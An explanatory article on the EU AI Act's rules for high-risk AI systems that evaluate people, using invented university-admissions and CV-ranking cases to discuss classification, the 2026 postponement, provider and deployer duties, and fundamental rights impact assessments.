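# The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems that evaluate people: fairness, fundamental rights and human oversight

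## What the AI Act requires of systems that evaluate people, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law on the sale and use of AI systems. The EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended it in July 2026. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. Its stricter rules do not apply to most AI software, but they generally apply to software that helps decide who gets a university place or a job. The main duties of those who build and use such software start on 2 December 2027.

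Two invented cases make the rules easier to follow. A university has 20,000 applications for 3,000 places. It buys a tool that scores each applicant on grades, essay and references, and admissions staff read the files in order of score. An employer has 600 CVs for one post. Its tool ranks them, and the recruiter opens the top 40. A person makes the final choice in both cases, but nobody at the employer reads the other 560 CVs.

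### Four tiers of risk

The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, and much less the technology itself. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, divides AI systems into four categories in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Act bans practices in its highest risk category, unacceptable risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine of them, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. An employer therefore cannot lawfully use software to infer employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

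The Act allows high-risk systems if they meet certain conditions. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. Others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education and employment. The Commission's examples include exam scoring and CV-sorting software, so the admissions tool and the CV ranker are both high-risk unless an exemption applies.

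The next tier down covers systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. All other systems carry minimal risk and no obligations. When the Act was proposed, an estimated 85% of AI systems fell into this group. That figure is several years old, and it doesn't show how many people are affected, since one popular CV ranker can process more applicants than a thousand obscure tools.

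The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and grades their answers must meet the high-risk rules, and it must also be clear to applicants that they are talking to a machine. The same software can also change tier depending on its use. A language model that summarises meeting notes is minimal-risk, but becomes part of a high-risk system once a company builds it into a CV ranker. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a report by the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), stresses that the risks vary with the area and context of use.

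### Provider, deployer and affected person

The Act gives most of its duties to two parties, the provider and the deployer, both defined in Article 3. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that article as amended. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the two cases above, the software companies are the providers, and the university and the employer are the deployers. A university whose own IT department builds the scoring tool is both, because Article 3 counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

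The Act can also apply to providers and deployers outside the EU. A Californian company that sells its CV ranker in the EU is a provider under the Act, just as an EU company would be. The Act also covers providers and deployers abroad when the system's output is used in the EU, so an agency that ranks CVs in Texas for a job in Lyon falls under the rules.

Applicants are "affected persons". Article 2 includes affected persons located in the EU in the Act's scope, but Article 3 does not define the term. Applicants usually have no contract with the provider and may not know that the tool exists. Most duties on providers and deployers involve documents that public authorities can inspect but applicants cannot. Only a few, such as the duty to explain certain decisions, give applicants something they can request.

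### Why a product-safety law protects fundamental rights

The rights at stake come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, the EU's bill of rights, which has the same legal rank as its treaties. *Recital 48* lists the ones that matter for classifying a system as high-risk. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but impose no duties themselves.) For a person under evaluation, the important entries are:

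- non-discrimination, gender equality and the rights of persons with disabilities;
- education, and workers' rights;
- private life and the protection of personal data;
- an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to challenge a violation before a court.

The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It affects private employers and software companies mostly through ordinary legislation, such as the equal-treatment directives and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is another such law, but its structure is unusual. Recital 9 ties it to the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU rules on products such as toys and lifts.

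The AI Act follows the same sequence as other EU product law. The law sets requirements for a product. The manufacturer checks the product against them, usually with the help of technical standards, records the evidence and attaches the CE mark. Only then may it sell the product. National inspectors can later demand the file and order a bad product off the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Recital 46*, a high-risk system may be sold or used only if it meets mandatory requirements.

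This choice partly reflects the EU's legal powers. The Charter gives the EU no new competence to legislate, whereas Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets it harmonise national rules to support the internal market. Some member states had already considered their own AI rules, and the Act's recitals cite the risk of 27 diverging regimes as a reason for common rules.

There is also a practical argument for checking systems before they are sold, and it is probably the better one. Discrimination law mostly depends on a complaint from the person who suffered, while a check before sale doesn't require the victim to notice anything. An applicant whose CV was ranked 312th out of 600 sees only a rejection. He doesn't know how the tool ranked anyone else, so he has nothing to base a complaint on. The Commission's overview similarly notes that it is often impossible to find out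 why an AI system produced a result, which makes it hard to establish that someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring.

Whether a CV ranker discriminates depends on who applies, how many files the recruiter opens and what the employer does with the list, and the provider cannot check all of that in advance. The Act partly deals with this by giving duties to deployers as well. For example, a university that buys an admissions tool must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's text of *Recital 96* applies this assessment to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services, such as education. An ordinary private employer with a CV ranker is not among them.

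Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, thinks the Act's underlying approach is weak because it relies primarily on risk and does not centre on principles written specifically for AI. The objection has some force here, because the Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination but sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's scores.

Under Recital 9, the Act leaves existing data protection law, employment law and remedies intact, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. Article 2(11) also lets member states keep or pass rules that better protect workers against their employers' use of AI. It is less clear whether this covers job applicants, and Article 2 has no equivalent clause for students.

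### From proposal to postponement

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, according to Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024). European Sources Online records the later steps. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and both had approved the text by 21 May 2024. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and came into force on 1 August 2024.

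Article 113 sets a separate date of application for each part of the Act, so the high-risk duties did not start when the Act came into force. For Annex III systems, the date was originally 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

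According to the Omnibus's recitals, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance cost more than the legislators expected. The Commission had first proposed to tie the start date to the availability of standards and guidance. The Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, as the Brussels think tank CERRE recounts in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will apply even if the standards are still not ready.

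Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. That description is largely accurate for systems that evaluate people, since the core requirements on risk, data and human oversight barely changed. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks its demands are reasonable could be just as dissatisfied, because applicants now wait sixteen more months for the protection.

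Some smaller changes also matter. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The amended Article 27 in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. A new Article 4a lets deployers as well as providers use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to look for bias.

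Sources disagree on these dates, but the Regulation itself settles them. Many older news articles give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with later updates, gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Omnibus was adopted, which does not match the Regulation's footnotes. The Commission's FAQ has the new starting dates but the old cut-off for systems already on the market.

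The dates for some rules did not change. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the original bans and the AI literacy rule have applied since 2 February 2025, and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), if a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the rules began to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. For every copy, the relevant date is the first sale of that type and model.

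Suppose a company first sells its CV ranker on 15 November 2027, to a supermarket chain, and sells the same tool, unchanged, to a bank in March 2029. Neither the company nor the bank has any high-risk duties under the Act, although the bank bought the tool fifteen months after the rules began. If the first sale had been three weeks later, on 6 December 2027, all the high-risk duties would apply to every copy. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to find one customer before December 2027. The Act's bans still apply to old systems, as do the older laws on data protection and discrimination.

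How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. *Recital 177* equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", and *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may qualify. So if the company replaces its ranking model with a quite different one in 2029, it will probably have to comply in full.

Smaller updates are harder to judge. Article 3 defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check before sale. Old systems never had this assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. CERRE reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, is preparing guidelines. Until they appear, a provider keeps the exemption if it leaves an old tool alone but may lose it by redesigning the tool to make it fairer.

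Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. If the university's admissions tool dates from 2026 and the university counts as a public authority, that deadline applies. A private university could keep using the same tool indefinitely without complying. Article 3 does not define "public authority", so whether a university with a mixed status counts as one may differ between countries.

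### The duties and their dates

The Omnibus postponed only Articles 6 to 27 (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3). The rules on conformity assessment, registration, monitoring after sale and the right to an explanation are elsewhere in the Act and formally kept the general date of 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. On the most natural reading, these duties therefore have no practical effect for Annex III systems before then. The table marks them "in practice".

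| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support staff's understanding of AI | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 5 | Keep out of banned practices, such as emotion recognition at work | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025; newest bans, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| 50 | Let people know that they are interacting with AI | Mainly provider | 2 August 2026 |
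| 6 | Determine whether the system is high-risk | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 10 | Check the data for quality and bias | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 11–13 | Write technical documentation, build in logging, supply instructions | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
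| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs, inform workers and applicants | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other deployers | 2 December 2027 |
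| 43 | Carry out a conformity assessment before sale | Provider | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| 49 | Register in the EU database | Provider; also deployers that are public authorities | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| 72–73 | Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Provider | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the person concerned on request | Deployer | 2 December 2027 in practice |

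## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider classifies its own system before selling it or putting it into service, and no authority has to approve the result. The provider first checks whether the Act bans the practice, then whether Annex III lists the intended use, and finally whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. These questions arise only for AI systems, which under Article 3(1) must infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. A simple spreadsheet that adds up exam marks is therefore outside the Act.

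The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which covers Annex III in nearly 150 pages and classifies dozens of invented systems. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and a final version may since have replaced it. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. This matters because a few of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile with the Act's wording.

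### Banned practices that come close to evaluation

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers only tools that use biometric data. The European Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the wording of a typed text. A video-interview tool that marks applicants down for looking nervous is therefore almost certainly illegal. A tool that rates the tone of an admissions essay probably isn't, though it will be high-risk if the rating affects who gets in.

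The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) is harder to apply. It covers systems that rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A tool in one of the European Commission's recruitment examples comes close to this. It combines an applicant's employment record, social network history, credit data (where the law permits) and "controversial online activity" into a rating of low, medium or high risk. Employers can use the rating to reject applicants before anyone opens their files.

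The Commission classifies this tool as high-risk in its example and does not discuss the ban. But the ban may apply, because old posts and unpaid bills come from contexts that have little to do with the job, and the rating can lose someone the job. Where a ban and Annex III both apply, the ban prevails, so the provider of such a tool has to determine whether Article 5 prohibits it before starting on the high-risk requirements.

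### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III is a closed list. A dating app ranks people all day, but dating is not on the list, so the ranking alone doesn't make the app high-risk. The Commission can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act provides for a yearly review. The entries for education and employment are:

- **3(a):** determining access or admission to educational institutions, or assigning people to them;
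- **3(b):** evaluating learning outcomes;
- **3(c):** assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access;
- **3(d):** monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests;
- **4(a):** recruiting or selecting people, including targeted job advertisements, filtering of applications and evaluation of candidates;
- **4(b):** decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, allocation of tasks by behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour.

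Point 5 adds other evaluations of people, namely for public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance.

A system falls under an entry on the high-risk list if its intended purpose does. Article 3(12) defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the list by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising promotes the product for sorting applicants.

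For point 3(b), the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it is used for summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not if it is used for formative assessment, which only helps the student to improve. Software that proposes exam marks is therefore high-risk, and so is a learning assistant whose reports the teacher later uses for final grades, but a pronunciation trainer is not.

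The Commission also leaves out adaptive learning systems, which adjust the difficulty of the material to the student's performance. This is harder to defend, because point 3(b) expressly includes learning outcomes "used to steer the learning process", which is a fair description of adaptive software. A court could apply those words as written, so a company that sells adaptive maths software to schools takes a risk if it relies on the draft.

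Point 3(d) applies only during tests. The Commission reads it as excluding a university's use of a plagiarism checker on homework essays, because the students wrote them unsupervised and the checker does not monitor them live. A false accusation of plagiarism may still affect a student much as a false accusation of cheating in a test would.

In employment, point 4(a) can cover software used before anyone applies for a job. Software that profiles social media users to choose who sees a vacancy is high-risk because it affects who hears about the job. Point 4(a) does not cover an advertisement that every visitor to a nursing website can see, or tools that applicants control themselves, such as one that tailors a CV to a vacancy.

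Point 4(b) covers much of what happens after hiring, including for the self-employed. One of the European Commission's examples is a tutoring platform that suspends a teacher's account for a month if her score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The point does not cover assigning work by stated availability or sales feedback that only the worker sees. The Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" here as "monitor or evaluate", so software that systematically tracks a courier's speed would be covered even if it never rated him. But it says an exam tool must both monitor and detect to be covered by point 3(d), and it does not explain the difference.

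### Why a human decision-maker doesn't change the classification

Having a person make the final decision does not affect whether Annex III covers a tool. According to the European Commission, the only test at this stage is whether the tool's intended purpose includes a listed use, and a CV ranker has the same purpose whoever makes the final decision. Exempting systems because they have human oversight would also be circular. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so a provider would escape the Act's requirements by meeting one of them.

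The employer's recruiter can overrule the tool only on the 40 CVs she opens. The Commission asks only whether a tool appreciably influences the decision, and gives shortlisting and prioritising applicants as examples. Human involvement can matter later, when the provider claims an exemption, but only as evidence that the tool's own task is very limited.

### Split systems and agents

Dividing a ranker into separate parts doesn't avoid high-risk classification either. For example, one module might extract the text of each CV, a second count how many of the job's keywords it contains, and a third sort the files by that number. No single step sounds like an evaluation, but together they rank applicants. The European Commission treats the modules as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, in which case the text extractor can't be exempted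 separately.

The same applies to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision. Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill ten interview slots for an accounting job. The agent reads the inbox, compares the applicants and sends ten invitations. The employer didn't ask for a ranking, but the agent has still selected ten people and passed over the rest. A component stays out of the high-risk category only if it is separable and does not feed into the decision. For example, a calendar tool that offers times to people the recruiter has already chosen would stay out of the category.

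### The filter in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- **(a)** It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by degree level or finding duplicates.
- **(b)** It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing the language of a finished promotion report.
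- **(c)** It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- **(d)** It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating transcripts.

If a tool meets one of the conditions, its provider does not have to prove separately that it is low-risk, but if it meets none, the provider cannot rely on arguing that it is harmless. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The tool must not materially influence the outcome. A tool that scores documents, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", does not meet condition (a), and a tool that makes a recommendation on a specific case does not meet condition (d).

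A small difference in what software does can determine whether it is high-risk. The Commission exempts software that turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description, but if the software itself decides which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk.

A tool that meets one of the conditions for the exemption still does not qualify if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission divides into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the purpose is to predict something about them or judge them.

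### How the Commission classifies typical tools

The table shows some of the draft classifications. The education examples also appear in *Education and vocational training*, a European Commission web page for people who have to apply the Act.

| Tool | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates university applications, transcripts and test scores | High-risk, 3(a) | Influences who gets in |
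| Assigns pupils to schools by address, siblings and capacity | High-risk, 3(a) | Profiling, so no exemption |
| Proposes grades for work that counts towards a final mark | High-risk, 3(b) | Summative assessment |
| Watches students for cheating during an online exam | High-risk, 3(d) | Monitoring during a test |
| Chatbot that explains admission requirements | Outside Annex III | General information only |
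| Sorts application files into fixed categories and flags duplicates | Exempt, condition (a) | Narrow procedural task |
| Confirms or rejects a proctor's suspicion of cheating | Exempt, condition (b) | Improves a completed human activity |
| Ranks CVs or labels applicants "high fit" and "low fit" | High-risk, 4(a) | Main input for the shortlist |
| Schedules job interviews | Exempt, condition (a) | Logistics only |

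The university's scoring tool and the employer's CV ranker are clearly high-risk. Both use personal data to judge how suitable someone is, which is profiling, so neither provider can rely on the filter. The admissions chatbot is clearly not high-risk as long as it gives only general information. If it told the admissions office which users looked promising, it would be evaluating applicants.

### The proctor's suspicion

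The weakest example in the draft is a cheating check that the European Commission exempts under condition (b). During an online exam, a human proctor notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen. He then uses an AI system trained on known cases of cheating, which analyses the student's data, including unusual keystrokes and mouse movements, and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The proctor reads the report and may open a formal investigation.

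The tool appears to profile the student under the Commission's definition, because it automatically processes her personal data to judge her behaviour. Profiling rules out the exemption, whichever condition the tool meets. The Commission finds profiling in the school assignment tool, even though a child's address and siblings reveal far less about her than a report that she probably cheated. The Commission also notes that systems under point 3 will often profile people and should always be high-risk, even if they meet a filter condition.

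The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes behaviour, which weakens one possible defence of the example, that the tool establishes a fact about one exam and does not evaluate the student as a person. The tool's report is also an inference from how other people behaved when they cheated, unlike a check that the student entered the right password.

Condition (b) fits badly as well. A suspicion normally starts an inquiry, so it is odd to call it a completed activity. The tool can also reject the suspicion, whereas the Commission allows only improvements that leave the result essentially unchanged and do not affect anyone's legal position.

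Exempting software whenever a proctor suspects a student would also create a loophole. Software that watches all 400 students in an exam is high-risk, but its provider could then avoid the high-risk rules by adding a "check this student" button, even if the proctor pressed it for every student. A provider would be unwise to rely on this example when designing a product.

### How much the filter can exempt

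If judging a person nearly always means profiling, the filter can exempt very few tools that evaluate people. Most of the European Commission's other examples fit this pattern. The exempted tools schedule interviews, acknowledge applications, check a lawyer's bar membership against an official register and correct ambiguous wording in exam papers. One exempted tool produces a result for a student, but it only calculates a weighted average of grades that teachers have already given. It arguably isn't AI, because it infers nothing.

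The filter is still useful because point 4(a) covers recruitment systems in general. Without an exemption, the provider of an interview scheduler might have to carry out a conformity assessment. The filter mostly exempts tools that handle files and appointments, and it does little to help providers of scoring systems.

Condition (c) is the hardest to reconcile with the profiling rule. Recital 53 gives the example of a tool that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. A tool that flags that a particular teacher has suddenly become strict comes close to evaluating her performance at work, yet the Commission exempts this kind of tool without discussing profiling. It refuses the exemption to a recruitment tool that compares hiring decisions with past patterns and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, but it exempts an audit tool that works on anonymised records of past hiring.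 A provider that wants to rely on condition (c) is therefore safest if its tool examines decisions without data on who made them.

CV databases raise a similar problem. The Commission classifies as high-risk a tool that searches databases and websites by experience and skills and produces a shortlist. It exempts software that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search, even though recruiters search a database because they want a shortlist.

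The difference probably depends on who does the selecting. If a recruiter searches for a nursing diploma and the software lists alphabetically every CV that mentions one, the recruiter has made the selection. If the software puts the best match at the top, it has ranked the applicants. The Commission does not make this distinction itself, and a provider could turn the first kind of system into the second just by changing the default sort order.

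### What a provider must document and register

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should contain:

- the intended purpose of the system;
- the reason why Annex III covers it;
- the condition or conditions that apply, and why;
- the reason why the system does not profile people.

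The provider must give this document on request to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Nobody checks it beforehand. The authority can later re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. In the meantime the deployer has no high-risk duties either, so if a software company misclassifies its system, the employer using it has no duty under these rules to inform applicants.

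The provider must also register the exempted system in the EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the Digital Omnibus, but the Parliament and Council kept it, citing market surveillance and public accountability in the recitals. To simplify registration, they deleted two items from the information required by Annex VIII: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where it is available.

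The loss of the summary matters more. A university that is about to buy an admissions tool can still check the database to see which condition the provider relies on, for example condition (d), and the Commission encourages such checks. But the provider no longer has to explain in the entry why the condition applies. The university can ask the provider for the full assessment before it signs a contract, but a rejected applicant has no such leverage.

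### When a deployer becomes the provider

The provider's duties can pass to another organisation after the sale. Article 25(1) makes a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party the provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

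A university that buys an admissions tool and puts its own crest on it is an example of the first, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The change of purpose is likely to surprise more organisations, because general chatbots are so easy to use for new tasks. Suppose the employer replaces its CV ranker with a general chatbot, uploads the 600 CVs and asks for the best 40. Whether the employer becomes a provider depends largely on how the chatbot's vendor has described the product.

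When a vendor presents its chatbot as suitable for every kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chatbot is therefore already high-risk, the vendor is its provider, and an employer that uses it is an ordinary deployer.

If the vendor clearly rules out recruitment in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk just because it could be used for recruitment. An employer that uses it for recruitment anyway gives it a new purpose and becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, even though another company built the model.

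This gives vendors a good reason to exclude recruitment and leaves the employer in a difficult position. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and share the necessary information, and the Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An exclusion clear enough to make the employer a provider may therefore also free the vendor from having to help. An employer in that position would do better to buy a tool made for recruitment.

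An employer who prompts a chatbot to rank CVs seems to modify its intended purpose, because Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose AI systems and would achieve little if using one for a new purpose never counted. This is also open to some doubt, because the Act defines intended purpose through the provider's own materials, which the employer cannot rewrite, and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. On that reading, the employer is only misusing the chatbot, and nobody has a provider's duties for the resulting CV ranker.

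An employer that writes the chatbot into its hiring procedure, with a saved prompt and a fixed scoring scale, has probably changed the chatbot's purpose. It is much less clear what happens if one recruiter uses it for hiring once, against company policy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the three situations arises.

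## Assessing the risk to fundamental rights

The Act provides for two assessments of what a high-risk system could do to people's rights. The provider assesses the product under Article 9. Some deployers must then assess their own use of it under Article 27 before they start. The division makes sense because a company that sells an admissions tool to a university knows how the scoring works, which the university cannot see, but doesn't know how the university's staff work or how many files they will read.

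### The provider's risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to run and document a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider has to repeat four steps:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
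- evaluate any further risks that show up in data from after the sale;
- adopt measures against the risks.

Suppose the admissions tool gives lower scores to applicants who write their essays in a second language, although universities want to assess only the content. When the tool is used as intended, staff read these applicants' files later than they should. Misuse could do more damage. A university short of staff might reject everyone who scores below 60 points without reading their files, even if the instructions forbid it, and the provider has to estimate that risk as well.

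Article 9 requires measures against the risks identified in the first step, which covers only intended use. Read literally, it would require the provider to evaluate the automatic cut-off but not to act on it. That can hardly be the aim, since the provider must also reduce the overall risk to an acceptable level and describe the risks of foreseeable misuse in its instructions. A careful provider will therefore treat the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse alike.

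Article 9(5) requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce each risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add controls where appropriate, and give deployers information and, if necessary, training. In the example, the company would first retrain the model or drop the essay score. It could rely on a flag next to doubtful scores only if a problem remained.

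Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or "adequate technical information", so it doesn't govern how many readers the university employs. But that information can include almost anything the provider knows, so Article 9 still covers some risks that the provider can't reduce through design or development. If universities tend to stop reading after 6,000 files, the instructions can at least state how many strong applicants the tool usually places below that point.

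The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them before selling it. For example, the company could rewrite 1,000 essays in simpler language without changing their content, having decided beforehand that the score may shift by more than five points for at most 5% of them. If the score shifts that much for 8%, the tool has failed, and raising the limit to 10% afterwards would defeat the purpose of the rule. But the company could have chosen 10% from the start, because the Act prescribes neither the threshold values nor the measure of fairness.

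Finally, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. This matters for the admissions tool because many university applicants are 17. But Article 9 only requires the provider to consider the question and does not set stricter limits for minors.

### Residual risk

The Act calls the risk that remains after all these measures residual risk. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who judges this or by what standard.

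In practice, the provider judges whether the risk is acceptable, because it generally carries out its own conformity assessment for education and employment systems. A lift manufacturer in the same position can draw on accident statistics and agreed safety margins, but there is no agreed limit on how many unfair rejections an admissions tool may cause. The provider also has an interest in finding the risk acceptable, because it wants to sell the product. A market surveillance authority can later demand the documents and reach a different conclusion, but no outsider has to look at them before the sale.

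### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 applies to the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private entities that provide public services;
- any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

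A public university must therefore assess its admissions tool. A private university very probably must do so too, since Recital 96 names education among the public services. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV ranker does not have to carry out the assessment. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the assessment mandatory for "most deployers" of high-risk systems, but that overstates how many deployers must carry it out.

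For deployers other than lenders and insurers, the obligation depends on what kind of organisation they are, not on what they use the AI for. A public university that uses AI to rank CVs for a laboratory technician job has to carry out the assessment. On a literal reading, so does a private hospital that uses it to hire an accountant. A chemicals company can use the same tool to fill the same jobs without an assessment.

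The rule on registering in the EU database uses a narrower term, "public authorities". A private university may therefore have to assess its admissions tool without having to register as its user.

### Whether private employers should be exempt

One argument for the exemption is that the Charter mainly binds public bodies. People also depend on the state more than on any one company, because a job applicant can try another employer but can't claim housing benefit from another state. FRA (2025) mentions public benefits and asylum among the areas where AI can affect rights most deeply. A further argument is that a small firm that hires twice a year through a job site lacks the resources to assess how its use of the system affects every right in the Charter.

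The Charter argument has two weaknesses. The Act already requires the assessment from banks and insurers, most of which are private. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) also points out that Charter rights can apply between private parties when EU legislation gives expression to a general principle such as non-discrimination. The equal-treatment directives do this for recruitment.

A bigger problem is that neither article fully covers some risks. The recruiter in the example opens only 40 of 600 CVs, a cut-off that the ranker's provider can warn about but can't change. If the ranker puts most of the older applicants at around 100th place, the harm comes from the ranking and the cut-off together, and Article 27 doesn't require the employer or anyone else to assess that combination.

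Sirpa Rautio, the director of FRA, says that assessing these risks is good for business, but not many companies will do it voluntarily if it takes time and mainly benefits rejected applicants. The burden justifies exempting small firms, but not really a retailer with 50,000 applicants a year. A threshold based on the number of applicants would have matched the risk better than a distinction between public and private organisations.

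### What the deployer must assess and report

Article 27(1) lists six elements. For the admissions tool, the university would have to describe:

- **(a)** the process in which it uses the tool, including that staff read files in order of score;
- **(b)** the period and frequency of use, such as once per applicant from January to May each year;
- **(c)** the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect in this particular context;
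- **(d)** the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's instructions;
- **(e)** how it will implement human oversight;
- **(f)** what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a complaints procedure.

Element (d) connects the two assessments. The provider includes its Article 9 findings in the instructions for use, and the university applies them to its own applicants. The university must also monitor the tool and inform the provider where relevant, and the provider uses such data in its next round of risk management.

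The main weakness is that the instructions need to describe the tool's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". If the provider leaves out figures for applicants with disabilities, the university has to run its own tests or guess. It would be wise to insist on these figures before signing the contract.

The obligation applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider has already carried out. This saves work, but a vendor could give the same document to many universities, and a university that accepts it unchanged will struggle to address element (c), which concerns the people affected in its own context. For example, the applicants at risk at an art school that reads portfolios differ from those at a medical school that selects on grades.

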